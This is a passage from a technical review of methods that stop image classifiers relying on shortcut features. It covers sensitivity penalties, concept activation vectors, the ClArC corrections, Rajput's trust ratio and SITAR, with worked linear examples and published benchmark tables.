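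To see why, write w₀ in terms of the eigenvectors of Σ′, the directions that Σ′ stretches without turning. The penalty divides the component along each eigenvector by 1 + 2λμ, where μ is the strength of the penalty in that direction. As λ grows, components with positive μ shrink towards zero, while those with μ = 0 stay the same. Suppose a classifier recognises water by its colour and its ripples, with a weight of 0.5 on each. Penalising only the colour reduces its weight to 0.1 at λ = 2 and almost to zero at λ = 1,000, while the weight on the ripples stays at 0.5.

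Rajput therefore recommends an even penalty as the default when the nuisance directions are unknown, because it covers all of them. He measures success by drift, the average squared movement when the nuisance changes. In the table, the even penalty reduces the squared spurious weight from 0.64 to 0.07, so drift along that axis falls by a factor of about nine.

This recommendation does not carry over to shortcuts. The theorem applies to changes that do not affect the label, such as sensor noise or a different stain, and the paper excludes spurious correlation with the label. Reducing all the weights makes the output less sensitive to small disturbances. But a shortcut causes errors because the spurious weight is too large relative to the core weight, and an even penalty may not change that ratio. Rajput also proves, in another linear model, that if the nuisance is correlated with the label,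 the most accurate predictor on the training distribution remains sensitive to the nuisance.

An even penalty also uses most of its budget on directions that do not matter. With 50 axes, one nuisance direction and a large λ, a penalty on the nuisance direction alone reduces drift 2,500 times as much as an even penalty with the same budget.

The evidence from trained networks is mixed. In one of Rajput's experiments, the language model CodeBERT had to recognise whether two pieces of code do the same thing, with variable names as the nuisance. After he renamed the variables, balanced accuracy was 77% without a penalty and 87% with a penalty on sensitivity to the names. Penalising the wrong coordinates reduced it to 69%. This was a single training run. In his experiment on pictures of clothing, where penalising the right directions had only slightly beaten penalising the wrong ones, an even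 penalty reached 61.6% accuracy at λ = 2, about the same as penalising the wrong directions. Penalising the right directions reduced drift more than the even penalty did only at strengths above about 32.

### Escaping the penalty by rescaling

Rajput's penalty acts on the Jacobian of the encoder, not the whole network. As he notes, a network can therefore shrink the representation and enlarge the head's weights to match, which reduces the penalty without changing the predictions. Penalising the output's Jacobian instead can prevent this, as can weight decay, which penalises large head weights.

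These two remedies have different effects. In *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, Wang, He and Cui (2026) use the mathematics of Landau theory, which physicists use to describe phase transitions such as the loss of magnetism in heated iron. They ask when a penalty of finite strength removes a feature completely and when it only shrinks the feature's influence.

Their basic model has one feature, an encoder weight w and a head weight θ. The feature's influence on the output is β = wθ, and without an invariance penalty, training minimises

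−aβ + ½mβ² + ½μ(w² + θ²).

Here a measures how well the feature predicts the label, m is the curvature of the loss and μ is the strength of weight decay. One can then add either an encoder penalty, ½λγw², or an output penalty, ½λγβ², where γ measures how much the feature's behaviour varies between training environments. For positive a above μ, the results are

encoder penalty: β = max(0, a − √(μ(μ + λγ)))/m,

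output penalty: β = (a − μ)/(m + λγ).

The difference comes from how the penalties behave near β = 0. With the encoder penalty, producing a given β adds at least √(μ(μ + λγ))·|β| to the objective, whatever combination of w and θ is used. Using the feature lowers the objective by a·|β| to first order, so once the square root exceeds a, even a tiny β raises the objective overall. The output penalty grows with β², which is negligible compared with a·|β| when β is small, so the feature always keeps some influence.

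With a = 0.8, m = 1, μ = 0.1 and γ = 1, the feature's influence is:

| Penalty strength λ | Encoder penalty | Output penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| 6.3 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.007 |

The encoder penalty removes the feature once λ reaches (a²/μ − μ)/γ, which is 6.3 here. Reducing weight decay to 0.01 raises this threshold to about 64. Without weight decay there is no finite threshold, because the network can avoid the penalty by rescaling its weights.

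Tangent propagation penalises the output's derivative, so in this model it only shrinks the shortcut. That may be enough for correct predictions, as in the linear example, where a spurious weight of 0.16 did no harm. But at its threshold, the encoder penalty reduces the encoder weight to zero, so the representation no longer carries the feature and a new head cannot recover it. A sensitivity penalty can therefore produce representation-level invariance if it acts on the encoder and the head has weight decay.

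Neither penalty harms a core feature with γ = 0. If γ is small but positive, and the core feature predicts the label well enough, the encoder penalty removes the core feature only at a higher λ than it needs to remove the shortcut, so there is a range of λ that removes the shortcut and keeps the core feature. In experiments with estimated penalties, core features were harmed at lower penalty strengths with 256 training examples per environment than with 8,192, because the smaller samples gave noisier estimates of what varies.

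With several features, the output penalty can be more precise than the encoder penalty. Suppose two coordinates respond equally to the background, so their difference does not respond to it. Encoder weights of (1, −1) cancel the background, so the encoder penalty is zero. But if the head multiplies the coordinates by 2 and 1, the output weights become (2, −1) and the background affects the prediction again, which increases the output penalty but not the encoder penalty.

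Wang and colleagues use the same analysis to classify existing methods. They predict that matching the average representation across environments can remove a shortcut at a finite penalty strength. Invariant risk minimisation mainly shrinks the shortcut, but a stronger penalty does not always shrink it further. Domain-adversarial training can be unstable and vary between random seeds. Experiments with small nonlinear networks showed broadly the same patterns. The formulas for β are exact only for the simple model and approximate near the threshold for other smooth objectives. The theory also does not give a value for γ, and the training environments alone may not determine it.

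### Too much invariance

A classifier that gives every photograph the same answer is insensitive to the background, but also to the bird. A penalty that is too strong, or that acts on the core direction, moves a network towards this failure. In the linear example, penalising the wrong axis reduced the core weight from 0.6 to 0.12.

Networks can ignore relevant features even without such a penalty. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* using an invertible network, whose input can be reconstructed exactly from its final vector. A few coordinates of that vector serve as the class scores, and the classifier ignores the rest. The researchers combined the class scores of one image with the remaining coordinates of another and ran the network backwards. Each resulting image looked like the second but had exactly the same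 class scores as the first.

This worked on handwritten digits and on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where the invertible network was about as accurate as standard networks of the time. Jacobsen and colleagues also used a gradient search to find images with different content but almost the same scores from a standard network, ResNet-152, so the problem is not specific to invertible networks.

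They trace it partly to the cross-entropy loss, which rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using every predictive feature. Once a few features are enough, the network can ignore the others. Measuring the response to background changes would not reveal this, so one also has to change the bird while keeping the background fixed and check that the prediction changes.

Their remedy adds a second classifier that tries to predict the label from the ignored coordinates, and trains the network to make that classifier fail. This pushes all information about the label into the class scores. But in the bird photographs the background also predicts the label, so the same training would push information about the background into the class scores. The remedy for too much invariance could therefore strengthen a shortcut, unless background and label are uncorrelated in the training data.

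## Estimating the nuisance direction from labelled examples

A sensitivity penalty needs a direction to act on. One can compute this direction for a rotation, but there is no formula for how a hospital's stain or a shirt collar changes a network's representation. One can instead estimate the direction from images labelled for whether the nuisance factor is present. These labels take less work than marking irrelevant pixels, and they also cover factors that affect the whole image, such as brightness.

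### Concept activation vectors

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in latent space that points from images without some property towards images with it. Kim and colleagues introduced these vectors in 2018 to measure how strongly a network's output responds to a property that people can recognise. They trained a linear classifier to separate the network's representations of the two sets of images and used its weight vector as the direction.

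A simpler estimate uses the covariance between the representation and the label. Let a(x) be the representation of image x at a chosen layer, let t be 1 if the property is present and 0 if not, and let bars denote averages. Then

h = Σ (a(x) − ā)(t − t̄),

with the sum running over the labelled images. For a yes-or-no property, h points along the difference between the two groups' mean representations.

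*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) explains that the images should all come from one class. In the earlier example, bird and background matched in 90% of photographs, so LEACE had to remove the direction (0.8, 1). The difference in means between all photographs with water backgrounds and all those with land backgrounds is that same direction, so it includes part of the bird feature. If we use only photographs of waterbirds, the difference is (0, 1), which contains only the background feature.

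### The best detector can point the wrong way

A classifier's weight vector can be a poor estimate of the direction even when the classifier works well. Suppose water raises z₂ by 1 and leaves z₁ alone, so the true direction is (0, 1). Lighting moves both coordinates together, so within each group they each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8. If this variation is normally distributed, the best linear detector of water has weights proportional to (−0.8, 1), because subtracting part of z₁ cancels much of the lighting.

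The cosine between this vector and the true direction is 0.78, so projecting the vector out leaves 62% of the shift that water causes. Penalizing the derivative along the vector can also leave the model dependent on water. For example, a head with weights (1, 0.8) has a derivative of zero in that direction, but its score still rises by 0.8 when water appears. The difference in means avoids the problem because the lighting averages out in both groups.

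Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) analysed this effect in *Navigating Neural Space* and found that rescaling the coordinates can also turn the classifier's weights away from the true direction. They still recommend classifier weights for detecting whether a property is present, the task the weights are optimised for.

One can measure the error of an estimated direction in a trained network by adding the nuisance factor to an image and comparing the resulting change in the representation with that direction. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, did this for VGG-16, a standard image network, on three datasets with artificial shortcuts. Correlation-based vectors had a cosine of over 90% with the average change, while vectors from four kinds of regression-based classifier were below 60%. Projecting out a vector with a cosine of 90% still leaves 44% of the length of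 the average change, and projecting out one with a cosine of 60% leaves 80%.

Alignment with the change in a single image is usually lower, partly because the artefact sometimes has little effect, as when a black timestamp lands on a dark background. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, measured average single-image cosines in ResNet-18. Correlation-based vectors estimated from ordinary dataset images reached 0.56 for a green box in pictures of cartoon birds and 0.47 for light reflections in photographs of skin. Classifier weights reached 0.04 and 0.33. Estimating the correlation-based vectors from pairs of the same image with and without the artefact raised their cosines to 0.82 and 0.62.

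### One direction, three corrections

Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) is a family of methods that use such a vector to correct a trained network. Anders and colleagues introduced two of them in 2022. Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) replaces each representation at test time with

a′ = a − h(h·(a − z⁻)),

where h has length 1 and z⁻ is the mean representation of images without the artefact. This sets the component along h to its usual value for such images.

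The duck from earlier is encoded as (0.9, 0.8) on the pond and (0.9, 0.1) on the lawn, and the head computes 2z₁ + 3z₂ with a threshold of 2.5. If land photographs have an average water coordinate of 0.1, P-ClArC turns both encodings into (0.9, 0.1). The duck then scores 2.1 in both places, which is below the threshold, so the prediction is invariant but wrong, and someone still has to adjust the head. P-ClArC was designed for a different case, in which the artefact appears in only one class and the head already correctly classifies images without it.

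Augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC) makes the opposite edit. It sets the component along h to its average for images with the artefact, then fine-tunes the head on the edited representations. Water no longer helps predict the label, because every image seems to contain it. But the coordinate now equals 0.8 for every image and acts as a constant, so training can lower the threshold to compensate and leave the weight of 3 in place. The network would then still respond to water in unedited images.

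Dreyer and colleagues proposed Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), which penalises the response directly. With f̃ for the part of the network above the chosen layer, it adds λ times

L_RR(x) = (∇ₐ f̃(a(x)) · h)²

to the usual loss during fine-tuning. This is tangent propagation at an inner layer, with h as the tangent vector. If the derivative were exactly zero everywhere, the head would give the same outputs as it does after projecting h out, but training only makes it small at the training images.

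Fine-tuning must keep the chosen layer and all layers below it frozen. Otherwise, these layers could learn to encode the artefact along another direction. The derivative along the old h would then be small while the output still depended on the artefact.

A network with several classes has several scores, and RR-ClArC combines them with a vector m that has one entry per class:

L_RR(x) = (∇ₐ [m · f̃(a(x))] · h)².

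Setting every entry to 1 can hide a shortcut. If the artefact raises one class score by 3 and lowers another by 3, the derivatives cancel and the penalty is zero. Dreyer and colleagues therefore draw each entry at random from −1 and +1 for every image. The cross terms then average out, leaving the sum of the squared derivatives, which is 18 here. Setting one class's entry to 1 and the others to 0 corrects only that class.

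### How the three corrections compare

Dreyer and colleagues tested the methods on VGG-16, ResNet-18 and a third image network, EfficientNet-B0, with four shortcuts:

- In photographs of skin lesions, they hid a message in the lowest bits of the pixel values of 8% or 12.5% of the melanoma images, depending on the network.
- In X-rays of children's hands, which the network sorts by age, they brightened 20% of the images in one age group.
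- In ImageNet, they added a timestamp to half of the images of tench, a kind of fish.
- In CelebA, they used an existing correlation between shirt collars and hair that is not blond.

All networks, including the uncorrected ones, were fine-tuned for ten epochs. The biased test images all contain the artefact. The table shows selected accuracies in percent, first on clean images and then on biased ones.

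| Network and data | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | A-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, skin lesions | 76.2 / 34.9 | 75.1 / 49.0 | 75.2 / 49.5 | 74.3 / 57.0 |
| VGG-16, hand X-rays | 78.8 / 49.8 | 78.9 / 77.4 | 77.8 / 69.0 | 78.8 / 77.7 |
| VGG-16, CelebA | 93.7 / 82.8 | 56.6 / 60.8 | 93.0 / 90.4 | 93.6 / 92.6 |
| ResNet-18, hand X-rays | 75.1 / 46.3 | 75.0 / 70.7 | 74.8 / 57.4 | 71.1 / 74.2 |
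| EfficientNet-B0, skin lesions | 84.2 / 62.9 | 19.7 / 29.6 | 77.7 / 72.8 | 78.7 / 75.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0, CelebA | 96.6 / 58.3 | 96.8 / 55.0 | 96.7 / 60.6 | 92.0 / 77.6 |

RR-ClArC had the best or joint best accuracy on biased images in all 12 combinations of network and dataset. It sometimes reduced accuracy on clean images, by 5.5 points for EfficientNet-B0 on skin lesions and 4.6 points on CelebA. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that the artefact shares directions with useful features, so the penalty also suppresses some of those features.

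The comparison with P-ClArC is not entirely fair, because Dreyer and colleagues fine-tuned the network in the ordinary way before projecting and did not retrain the head afterwards. The head therefore received representations unlike those it had learned from, which could explain much of the drop to 56.6% on clean CelebA images. RR-ClArC trains the head while applying the penalty. A-ClArC also trains the head, so it is a better comparison. RR-ClArC beat it on biased images in every combination, by 0.7 to 17 points.

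Dreyer and colleagues also tested the pixel-annotation method of Ross and colleagues. On CelebA, where one can mark the collar, its accuracy on biased images was within two points of RR-ClArC's for all three networks, a difference smaller than the standard errors. On skin lesions, the hidden message covers the whole image, so the annotation marks every pixel as irrelevant, and the method raised VGG-16's accuracy on biased images only to 42.8%.

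Making the derivative small did not completely remove the shortcut. For VGG-16 on skin lesions, RR-ClArC reduced the average size of the derivative along h by 97%, but accuracy was still 17 points lower on biased images than on clean ones. Part of the artefact's effect may lie outside the estimated direction, and derivatives are also a poor guide to the effect of large changes.

A better-aligned vector often improves the correction, but not always. Pahde and colleagues ran RR-ClArC on ResNet-18 with several kinds of vector. When the shortcut was a timestamp on skin images, a correlation-based vector raised biased accuracy from 54% to 73%, compared with at most 60% for regression-based vectors. It also reduced clean accuracy from 84% to 76%. On the brightened hand X-rays, a vector from logistic regression did better than the correlation-based one, with 74% against 67%.

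### Projection with a retrained head

Delzer and Bender compared P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, fine-tuning the head in both. They trained ResNet-18 from scratch on nine datasets, eight of which had 800 training images each. In those eight datasets, each rare combination of label and nuisance factor had only eight training images and two validation images. They measured average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the four combinations.

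P-ClArC improved on the uncorrected network in all nine cases and never collapsed as it had on CelebA. RR-ClArC did better than P-ClArC in eight of them, but its average lead over all nine was less than four points. In the ninth, a version of Camelyon17, RR-ClArC scored 75.1% and P-ClArC scored 81.5%. The datasets and networks differ from those of Dreyer and colleagues, but the results suggest that much of the projection's apparent weakness came from not retraining the head.

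RR-ClArC is also harder to tune. Delzer and Bender searched values of λ from 0.1 to 10 million, and small changes in the settings could greatly change the result. Some groups had only two validation images, so the best validation score was often due to luck. Delzer and Bender repeated the tests on five datasets with nuisance labels made by clustering heatmaps of what the network responds to. With these noisier labels, RR-ClArC beat P-ClArC on only two of the five. On microscope images of ovarian follicles, RR-ClArC scored 68.8%, compared with 72.5% for the uncorrected network and 78.3% for P-ClArC.

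The noisy labels caused some of this damage through model selection. In one task, detecting smiles, another RR-ClArC model trained with the same noisy labels did about as well as the best one trained with true labels, but the mislabelled validation images led the researchers to choose a worse model.

Neither method helped much when the nuisance factor was gender and the task was to recognise blond hair. RR-ClArC raised average group accuracy from 72.7% to 74.5% on one version of the dataset and from 76.2% to 78.6% on the other. A method that generates new training images with the nuisance factor changed reached 79.1% and 87.2%, respectively. Gender shows in many facial features, and one direction may not capture them all. Eight examples of each rare combination may also be too few to estimate even one direction well.

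### Correcting one class or only some images

An artefact for one class can be a useful feature for another. A timestamp should not lead a network to predict "tench", but illuminated digits help identify a digital clock. Dreyer and colleagues picked the 20 ImageNet classes whose scores rose most when they added a timestamp, and measured accuracy on clean images of those classes. In VGG-16, P-ClArC and A-ClArC noticeably reduced this accuracy. RR-ClArC did not noticeably reduce it when the penalty applied only to the tench score, but reduced it by a similar amount to the other two methods when the penalty applied to every class.

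A projection cannot affect only one class's score, because it changes the representation that all the scores use. But with a penalty on the tench score alone, adding a timestamp to a picture of a tench can still raise the digital clock's score above the tench's.

Reactive ClArC (R-ClArC), which Bareeva and colleagues proposed in 2024, instead applies the projection only to images that meet a condition. The condition can be that the network predicts a class associated with the artefact, that a detector finds the artefact, or both. Bareeva and colleagues restricted the projection because they found that clean images also vary along h, contrary to P-ClArC's assumption. In the cartoon bird data, clean images of one class had large components along the green-box direction, so projecting out that direction pushed them towards the other class.

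On clean skin images, P-ClArC reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 83.3% to 61.0%, while R-ClArC with the class condition kept it at 83.3%. As in the earlier comparison, the head was not retrained after projection. Suppressing ten different artefacts in the bird pictures at once reduced clean accuracy from 93.3% to 3.6% with P-ClArC, but did not reduce it with R-ClArC.

The gain on clean images can come with worse results on biased ones, because the condition sometimes fails to trigger. With a reflection added to every skin image, VGG-16 reached 20.1% without correction, 56.8% with P-ClArC and 47.7% with R-ClArC under the class condition. With R-ClArC under the condition that a detector finds the artefact, it reached only 27.6%. R-ClArC also doesn't fix entanglement, so the projection can still remove useful features from the images it edits.

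### The trust ratio

A nuisance factor may move the representation along several directions, and a penalty that misses one of them leaves the network sensitive to the factor. To estimate these directions, one can take pairs of inputs that differ only in the nuisance factor, compute the difference Δ between their representations, and average the matrices ΔΔᵀ over the pairs. The eigenvectors of this average with the largest eigenvalues are the directions along which the nuisance factor moves the representation most.

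Rajput (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Matching Principle?*, proposed a way to judge whether such an estimate is good enough to use. The trust ratio is

τ = ε/γ,

where ε bounds the error in the estimated matrix. If one keeps the top r directions, γ is the spectral gap, the difference between the eigenvalues numbered r and r + 1. A small τ means that the estimated directions are reliable.

A two-dimensional example shows why the gap matters. Suppose the true matrix has eigenvalues 5 and 1, and sampling adds an error of 0.4 to both off-diagonal entries. The top eigenvector turns by about 6 degrees, and τ is 0.1. If the eigenvalues are 5 and 4.8 instead, the same error turns it by 38 degrees, and τ is 2. In the second case, the nuisance moves the representation almost equally along both eigenvectors, so a small error can change which movement looks larger.

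Rajput proves a bound for the linear model of his earlier paper. If τ is below ½ and the task weights lie within the true nuisance directions, using the estimated directions instead of the true ones changes the remaining sensitivity to the nuisance by at most a constant times τ². For other task weights, the bound shrinks only in proportion to τ.

Rajput's proposed rule penalises the estimated directions when τ is small, penalises all directions evenly when τ is large, and mixes the two penalties in between. The cut-offs come from calibration, not the theorem. On real data, the theoretical error bound was so large that the rule would always have applied the even penalty, so he replaced the bound with a smaller practical estimate and set the cut-offs at 1 and 8. The rule can therefore use the estimated directions at values of τ that the theorem does not cover.

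The experiments on real data project the estimated directions out of fixed features and then fit a new logistic regression, rather than training with a penalty. This corresponds to the limit of an infinitely strong penalty on those directions. When the rule rejects the estimate completely, it leaves the features unchanged, so the experiments do not test the even penalty.

Always projecting gave mixed results:

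- On a network's representations of data from activity sensors, with missing channels and similar disturbances as the nuisance, it reduced accuracy in 6 of 6 settings.
- On the pixels of Fashion-MNIST clothing images rotated by up to 15 degrees, it improved accuracy in 6 of 6.
- On photographs of office objects from two sources, it helped in 3 of 4.

On the sensor data, Rajput's rule beat constant projection in all six settings, but it beat leaving the features alone in only three.

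Rajput attributes the failure on the sensor data to entanglement between the nuisance and the activity, which the trust ratio τ does not measure. If a nuisance direction also carries information about the label, removing it can hurt performance even when the estimate is perfect and τ is zero. τ can also be low when the pairs show a different kind of change from the one that will occur in use. The work is a single-author preprint. Its nuisance changes preserve the label and are not shortcuts, so it leaves open how well the ratio works for a background that predicts the label in training.

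## Guessing the nuisance direction from its correlation with the label

Computing a concept activation vector requires images labeled for the nuisance factor. Pal and colleagues propose a method, SITAR, that is meant to work without such labels and without shortcut-conflicting examples. It scores each latent axis by its correlation with the class label, treats the high-scoring axes as likely shortcuts, and trains the head to respond less to them. In the first version of their paper, from November 2025, they contrast SITAR with partitioning: "instead of a robust representation, we learn a robust function".

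### The algorithm

SITAR starts by training a β-VAE. The score of latent axis i is the absolute value of the correlation between the encoder's mean μᵢ and the label y over the training set:

vᵢ = |corr(μᵢ, y)|.

The head is a small network. During training it receives a noisy latent vector with the coordinates

z̃ᵢ = μᵢ + α vᵢ εᵢ,

where each εᵢ is a fresh draw from a standard bell curve and α sets the overall strength of the noise. An axis that predicts the label well therefore gets more noise. In ColorMNIST, one axis had a score of about 0.72, and moving along it changed the colour of the decoded image but not the shape of the digit. With α = 1, the noise on this axis has a variance of 0.52, compared with 0.01 on an axis with a score of 0.1.

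Training minimises

classification loss on z̃ + λ · change in the output caused by the noise.

The first term rewards correct predictions despite the noise, and the second, the consistency term, rewards outputs that stay the same when the noise changes.

### What the noise penalises

Pal and colleagues prove that this noise acts as a sensitivity penalty aimed at the high-scoring axes. Let f(z) be the vector of class scores, p the predicted probabilities and Jᵢ the column of the head's Jacobian for axis i. Let yₖ be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. For small noise, the same derivation as for noise on the inputs gives an average cross-entropy loss of about

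loss without noise + ½α² Σᵢ vᵢ² JᵢᵀHJᵢ + ½α² Σᵢ vᵢ² Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ) ∂²fₖ/∂zᵢ²,

where H = diag(p) − ppᵀ is the curvature of the cross-entropy loss. The first sum penalises the slope of the class scores along each axis, in proportion to the squared score of that axis. It is never negative. The second sum is the curvature term, which can have either sign.

The revised theorem includes the second sum, which the first version omitted even though both sums are of order α². The omission may matter little in practice, because the head uses ReLU units and is therefore piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero except where a unit switches on or off. A bigger limitation is that the formula only holds for small noise. In ColorMNIST, the noise on the colour axis is nearly as large as the usual spread of a β-VAE axis, which is about 1.

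If the consistency term is the average squared difference between the class scores with and without noise, it adds approximately

λα² Σᵢ vᵢ² ‖Jᵢ‖².

This also penalises the slope along high-scoring axes, but without the factor H.

### Results on ColorMNIST

The method assumes that the axes most correlated with the label are the spurious ones. If two balanced yes-or-no variables agree in a fraction a of cases, their correlation is 2a − 1. In the ColorMNIST training images, colour agrees with the label 90% of the time and digit class 75% of the time, so their correlations with the label are 0.8 and 0.5. The assumption therefore holds for ColorMNIST by construction.

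In the first version, SITAR reached 72.5% accuracy on the shifted test, where the ceiling is 75% and ERM scored 10.3%. Chroma-VAE achieved almost exactly the same accuracy by partitioning. SITAR's accuracy on the training distribution was 71.8%, so reversing the colours hardly affected it. In the revision, Pal and colleagues also varied the rate at which the colour matched the label in training. SITAR stayed at about 70% on the shifted test at every rate, while ERM fell to 0% when the colour always matched.

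Two further experiments removed parts of the method:

- With equal noise on every axis, accuracy on the shifted test was close to ERM's.
- With targeted noise but no consistency term, the network also behaved like one trained by ERM. Setting λ to 0.01 or 0.1 helped a little, and values from 1 to 10 brought accuracy close to the ceiling.

The second result is surprising because the theorem predicts a penalty from the noise alone. One possible reason, inferred from the formula but not established by the experiments, is that H becomes small when the network is confident, as with noise on the inputs. A network that has learned the colour rule is confident on most training images, so the noise penalises it only weakly. A consistency term on the class scores does not weaken when the network is confident.

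### A linear model of the ablations

There is also a simpler possible reason. The noise may reduce the head's reliance on colour without reducing it enough to change any predictions. To see how, code the label, the colour and the digit class as ±1, give colour and digit class one axis each, and train a linear head by minimising

½E(w·z − y)² + ½s Σᵢ vᵢ² wᵢ².

Noise alone gives s = α². A consistency term that compares the noisy score with the clean one raises this to s = α²(1 + 2λ). With the ColorMNIST settings of α = 1 and λ = 10, s is 21. Colour and digit class have a correlation of 0.4 with each other. The resulting weights are:

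| Training | Colour weight | Digit weight |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Targeted noise alone (s = 1) | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Targeted noise and consistency (s = 21) | 0.053 | 0.077 |
| Equal noise and consistency (s = 21) | 0.036 | 0.022 |

The larger weight decides the prediction whenever colour and digit disagree. Only targeted noise with the consistency term makes the digit weight larger than the colour weight, which would give 75% accuracy on the shifted test. In the other three rows the colour weight is larger, and the head would score 10%. Noise alone reduces the colour weight, as the theorem predicts, but not enough to change the accuracy.

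The two weights become equal at s = 3.5, or λ = 1.25 when α is 1, which is roughly where accuracy rose in the experiment. If colour agrees with the label 100% of the time, they become equal at a lower value, s = 3, because a stronger shortcut also receives more noise. This may be why SITAR did about equally well at every shortcut strength.

### When the core feature scores higher

The same penalty can create a shortcut if the core feature has the higher score. In the earlier example, the bird coordinate always matches the label and the background matches it 90% of the time, so their scores are 1 and 0.8. Without a penalty, their weights are 1 and 0. With s = 21, the weights become 0.044 for the bird and 0.053 for the background, so the head misclassifies every waterbird on land. This happens for any s above 2.25, whereas an even penalty never gives the background more weight than the bird.

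If the axes are uncorrelated with each other, the weight of an axis has a simple formula:

wᵢ = vᵢ / (1 + s vᵢ²),

taking the sign of each axis so that its correlation with the label is positive. The weight is largest at vᵢ = 1/√s, which is about 0.22 for s = 21. A strong penalty thus favours axes that predict the label weakly. It suppresses the strong predictors, whether they are spurious or not.

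A core feature can benefit from this if the encoder spreads it over several axes. Suppose the digit class depends equally on four independent axes, such as the slant of a stroke or the roundness of a loop. Each axis then has a correlation of only 0.5/√4 = 0.25 with the label. At s = 21, the formula gives each one a weight of 0.108, compared with 0.055 for colour, and together they have about four times the influence of colour. Correlation is therefore a rough measure of how simply the latent space encodes a predictive feature, and Pal and colleagues use it as a proxy for semantic simplicity. But a complex shortcut spread over many axes would also get low scores.

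### Evidence on which axes score highest

The scores can also be in the wrong order when a network prefers a shortcut because it is easier to learn. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) generated data in which the sign of a core feature predicted the label 90% of the time and the sign of a shortcut 85% of the time. They made the shortcut easier to learn by giving it 64 times the core feature's amplitude. Networks relied on the shortcut more than the statistically optimal classifier did, and this excess was larger in deeper networks.

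With the distributions they used, the core feature's correlation with the label is 0.79 and the shortcut's is 0.72. If a β-VAE encoded each on its own axis, SITAR would add 20% more noise variance to the core feature than to the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues found that image networks similarly favoured a large object over a smaller one that predicted the label better. On their version of Waterbirds, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds rose when they made the birds larger or removed the background's colour.

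Some evidence supports using correlation as a proxy. In experiments in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a network learned a shortcut more easily when it correlated more strongly with the true label. But in a version of Waterbirds with two shortcuts, the network initially learned one of them more slowly than the true label, so the features a network relies on are not always the ones it learns first.

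In the standard training sets of Waterbirds and CelebA, the core feature predicts the label better than the shortcut does. The group counts imply a correlation of about 0.87 between background and bird type, and about 0.31 between gender and blond hair. An axis that encoded bird type or hair colour perfectly would score 1 and receive more noise than an axis that encoded the shortcut. When Pal and colleagues remove all the shortcut-conflicting images, the shortcut also has a correlation of 1 with the label. The two features' scores can then differ only because of how the encoder has spread the features over its axes.

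Müller and colleagues' axis rankings for shortcut detection test this more directly. They ranked axes by two measures, the distance between the classes' distributions along the axis and the axis's weight in a linear classifier. Out of 32 axes, the colour axis ranked first on both measures in a version of coloured MNIST. In Waterbirds, the background axis ranked second on one measure and third on the other. In CelebA, the gender axis ranked third on both. These measures differ from SITAR's score, but they suggest that the shortcut axis is usually near the top, though not always first. SITAR can still reduce reliance on an axis that ranks third, but it may add more noise to the two axes above it, which may encode core features. Müller and colleagues call a strong relationship with the label necessary but not sufficient for a shortcut.

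Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, analysed a penalty similar to the one in the linear model above. It also penalises each feature with its own strength, but sets that strength to the inverse of the feature's estimated causal effect on the label. In one synthetic test, they made a shortcut by adding noise to the outcome. Penalties that did not use causal effects failed to remove it. The causal penalty removed it, but the researchers had supplied effects of 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for the other features. If the estimates are inaccurate, a model trained with this penalty can still rely on the shortcut.

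SITAR in effect replaces the causal estimate with a correlation with the label. This should work when the shortcut is nearly a copy of the label, because their correlation is then very high. But it ranks the features in the wrong order when the core feature predicts the label better than the shortcut does, as in the bird example.

### CelebA without shortcut-conflicting examples

Pal and colleagues trained on two CelebA tasks after removing every image that conflicted with the shortcut. In the first, every blond person in the training set was a woman and everyone else was a man. In the second, nobody labelled "attractive" was smiling and everyone else was. This reverses the weak correlation in the unfiltered test photographs, where people labelled "attractive" smile more often. The figures are percentages, averaged over three seeds.

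| Method | Blond hair: average | Blond hair: worst group | "Attractive": average | "Attractive": worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 64.2 | 27.5 | 54.4 | 15.3 |
| JTT | 64.7 | 26.3 | 54.4 | 20.9 |
| Chroma-VAE | 82.0 | 54.4 | 66.9 | 53.1 |
| SITAR | 81.1 | 58.9 | 63.6 | 61.0 |

SITAR had the best worst-group accuracy on both tasks, although random guessing would give 50%. Its 4.5-point lead over Chroma-VAE on blond hair is uncertain. The test set contains only 180 blond men, so if they were the worst group, the lead amounts to eight photographs. The lead of almost eight points on the second task is better supported, because every group has more than 4,000 test images. The Chroma-VAE figures match those Yang and colleagues had published and show no variation between seeds, so they probably do not come from new training runs under the same conditions.

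Pal and colleagues set the noise strength α to 1 for ColorMNIST, 0.1 for CelebA and 0.01 for Waterbirds, with λ at 10 for all three. Since the penalty grows with α², its coefficient was 100 times smaller for CelebA and 10,000 times smaller for Waterbirds than for ColorMNIST. A weak penalty can still have an effect, because the classification loss does not favour hair over gender when the training set has no shortcut-conflicting images.

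In the first version, Pal and colleagues tuned α and λ for accuracy on validation images with the same correlation as the training set, weighting both classes equally. On ColorMNIST, this criterion alone would favour turning the noise off, because ERM scored 89.7% on the training distribution, compared with 71.8% for SITAR.

### Results on pretrained features

In the first version of their paper, Pal and colleagues described SITAR's dependence on a β-VAE as a limitation. In the revision, they also applied SITAR to features from pretrained networks. They compared the results with those Liu and colleagues had reported for JTT, which also started from a pretrained network. The table also includes group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues used to minimise the training loss on the worst group. Group DRO requires a group label for every training image.

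| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA blond hair, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6 | 47.2 |
| JTT | 86.7 | 81.1 |
| SITAR | 87.3 | 81.1 |
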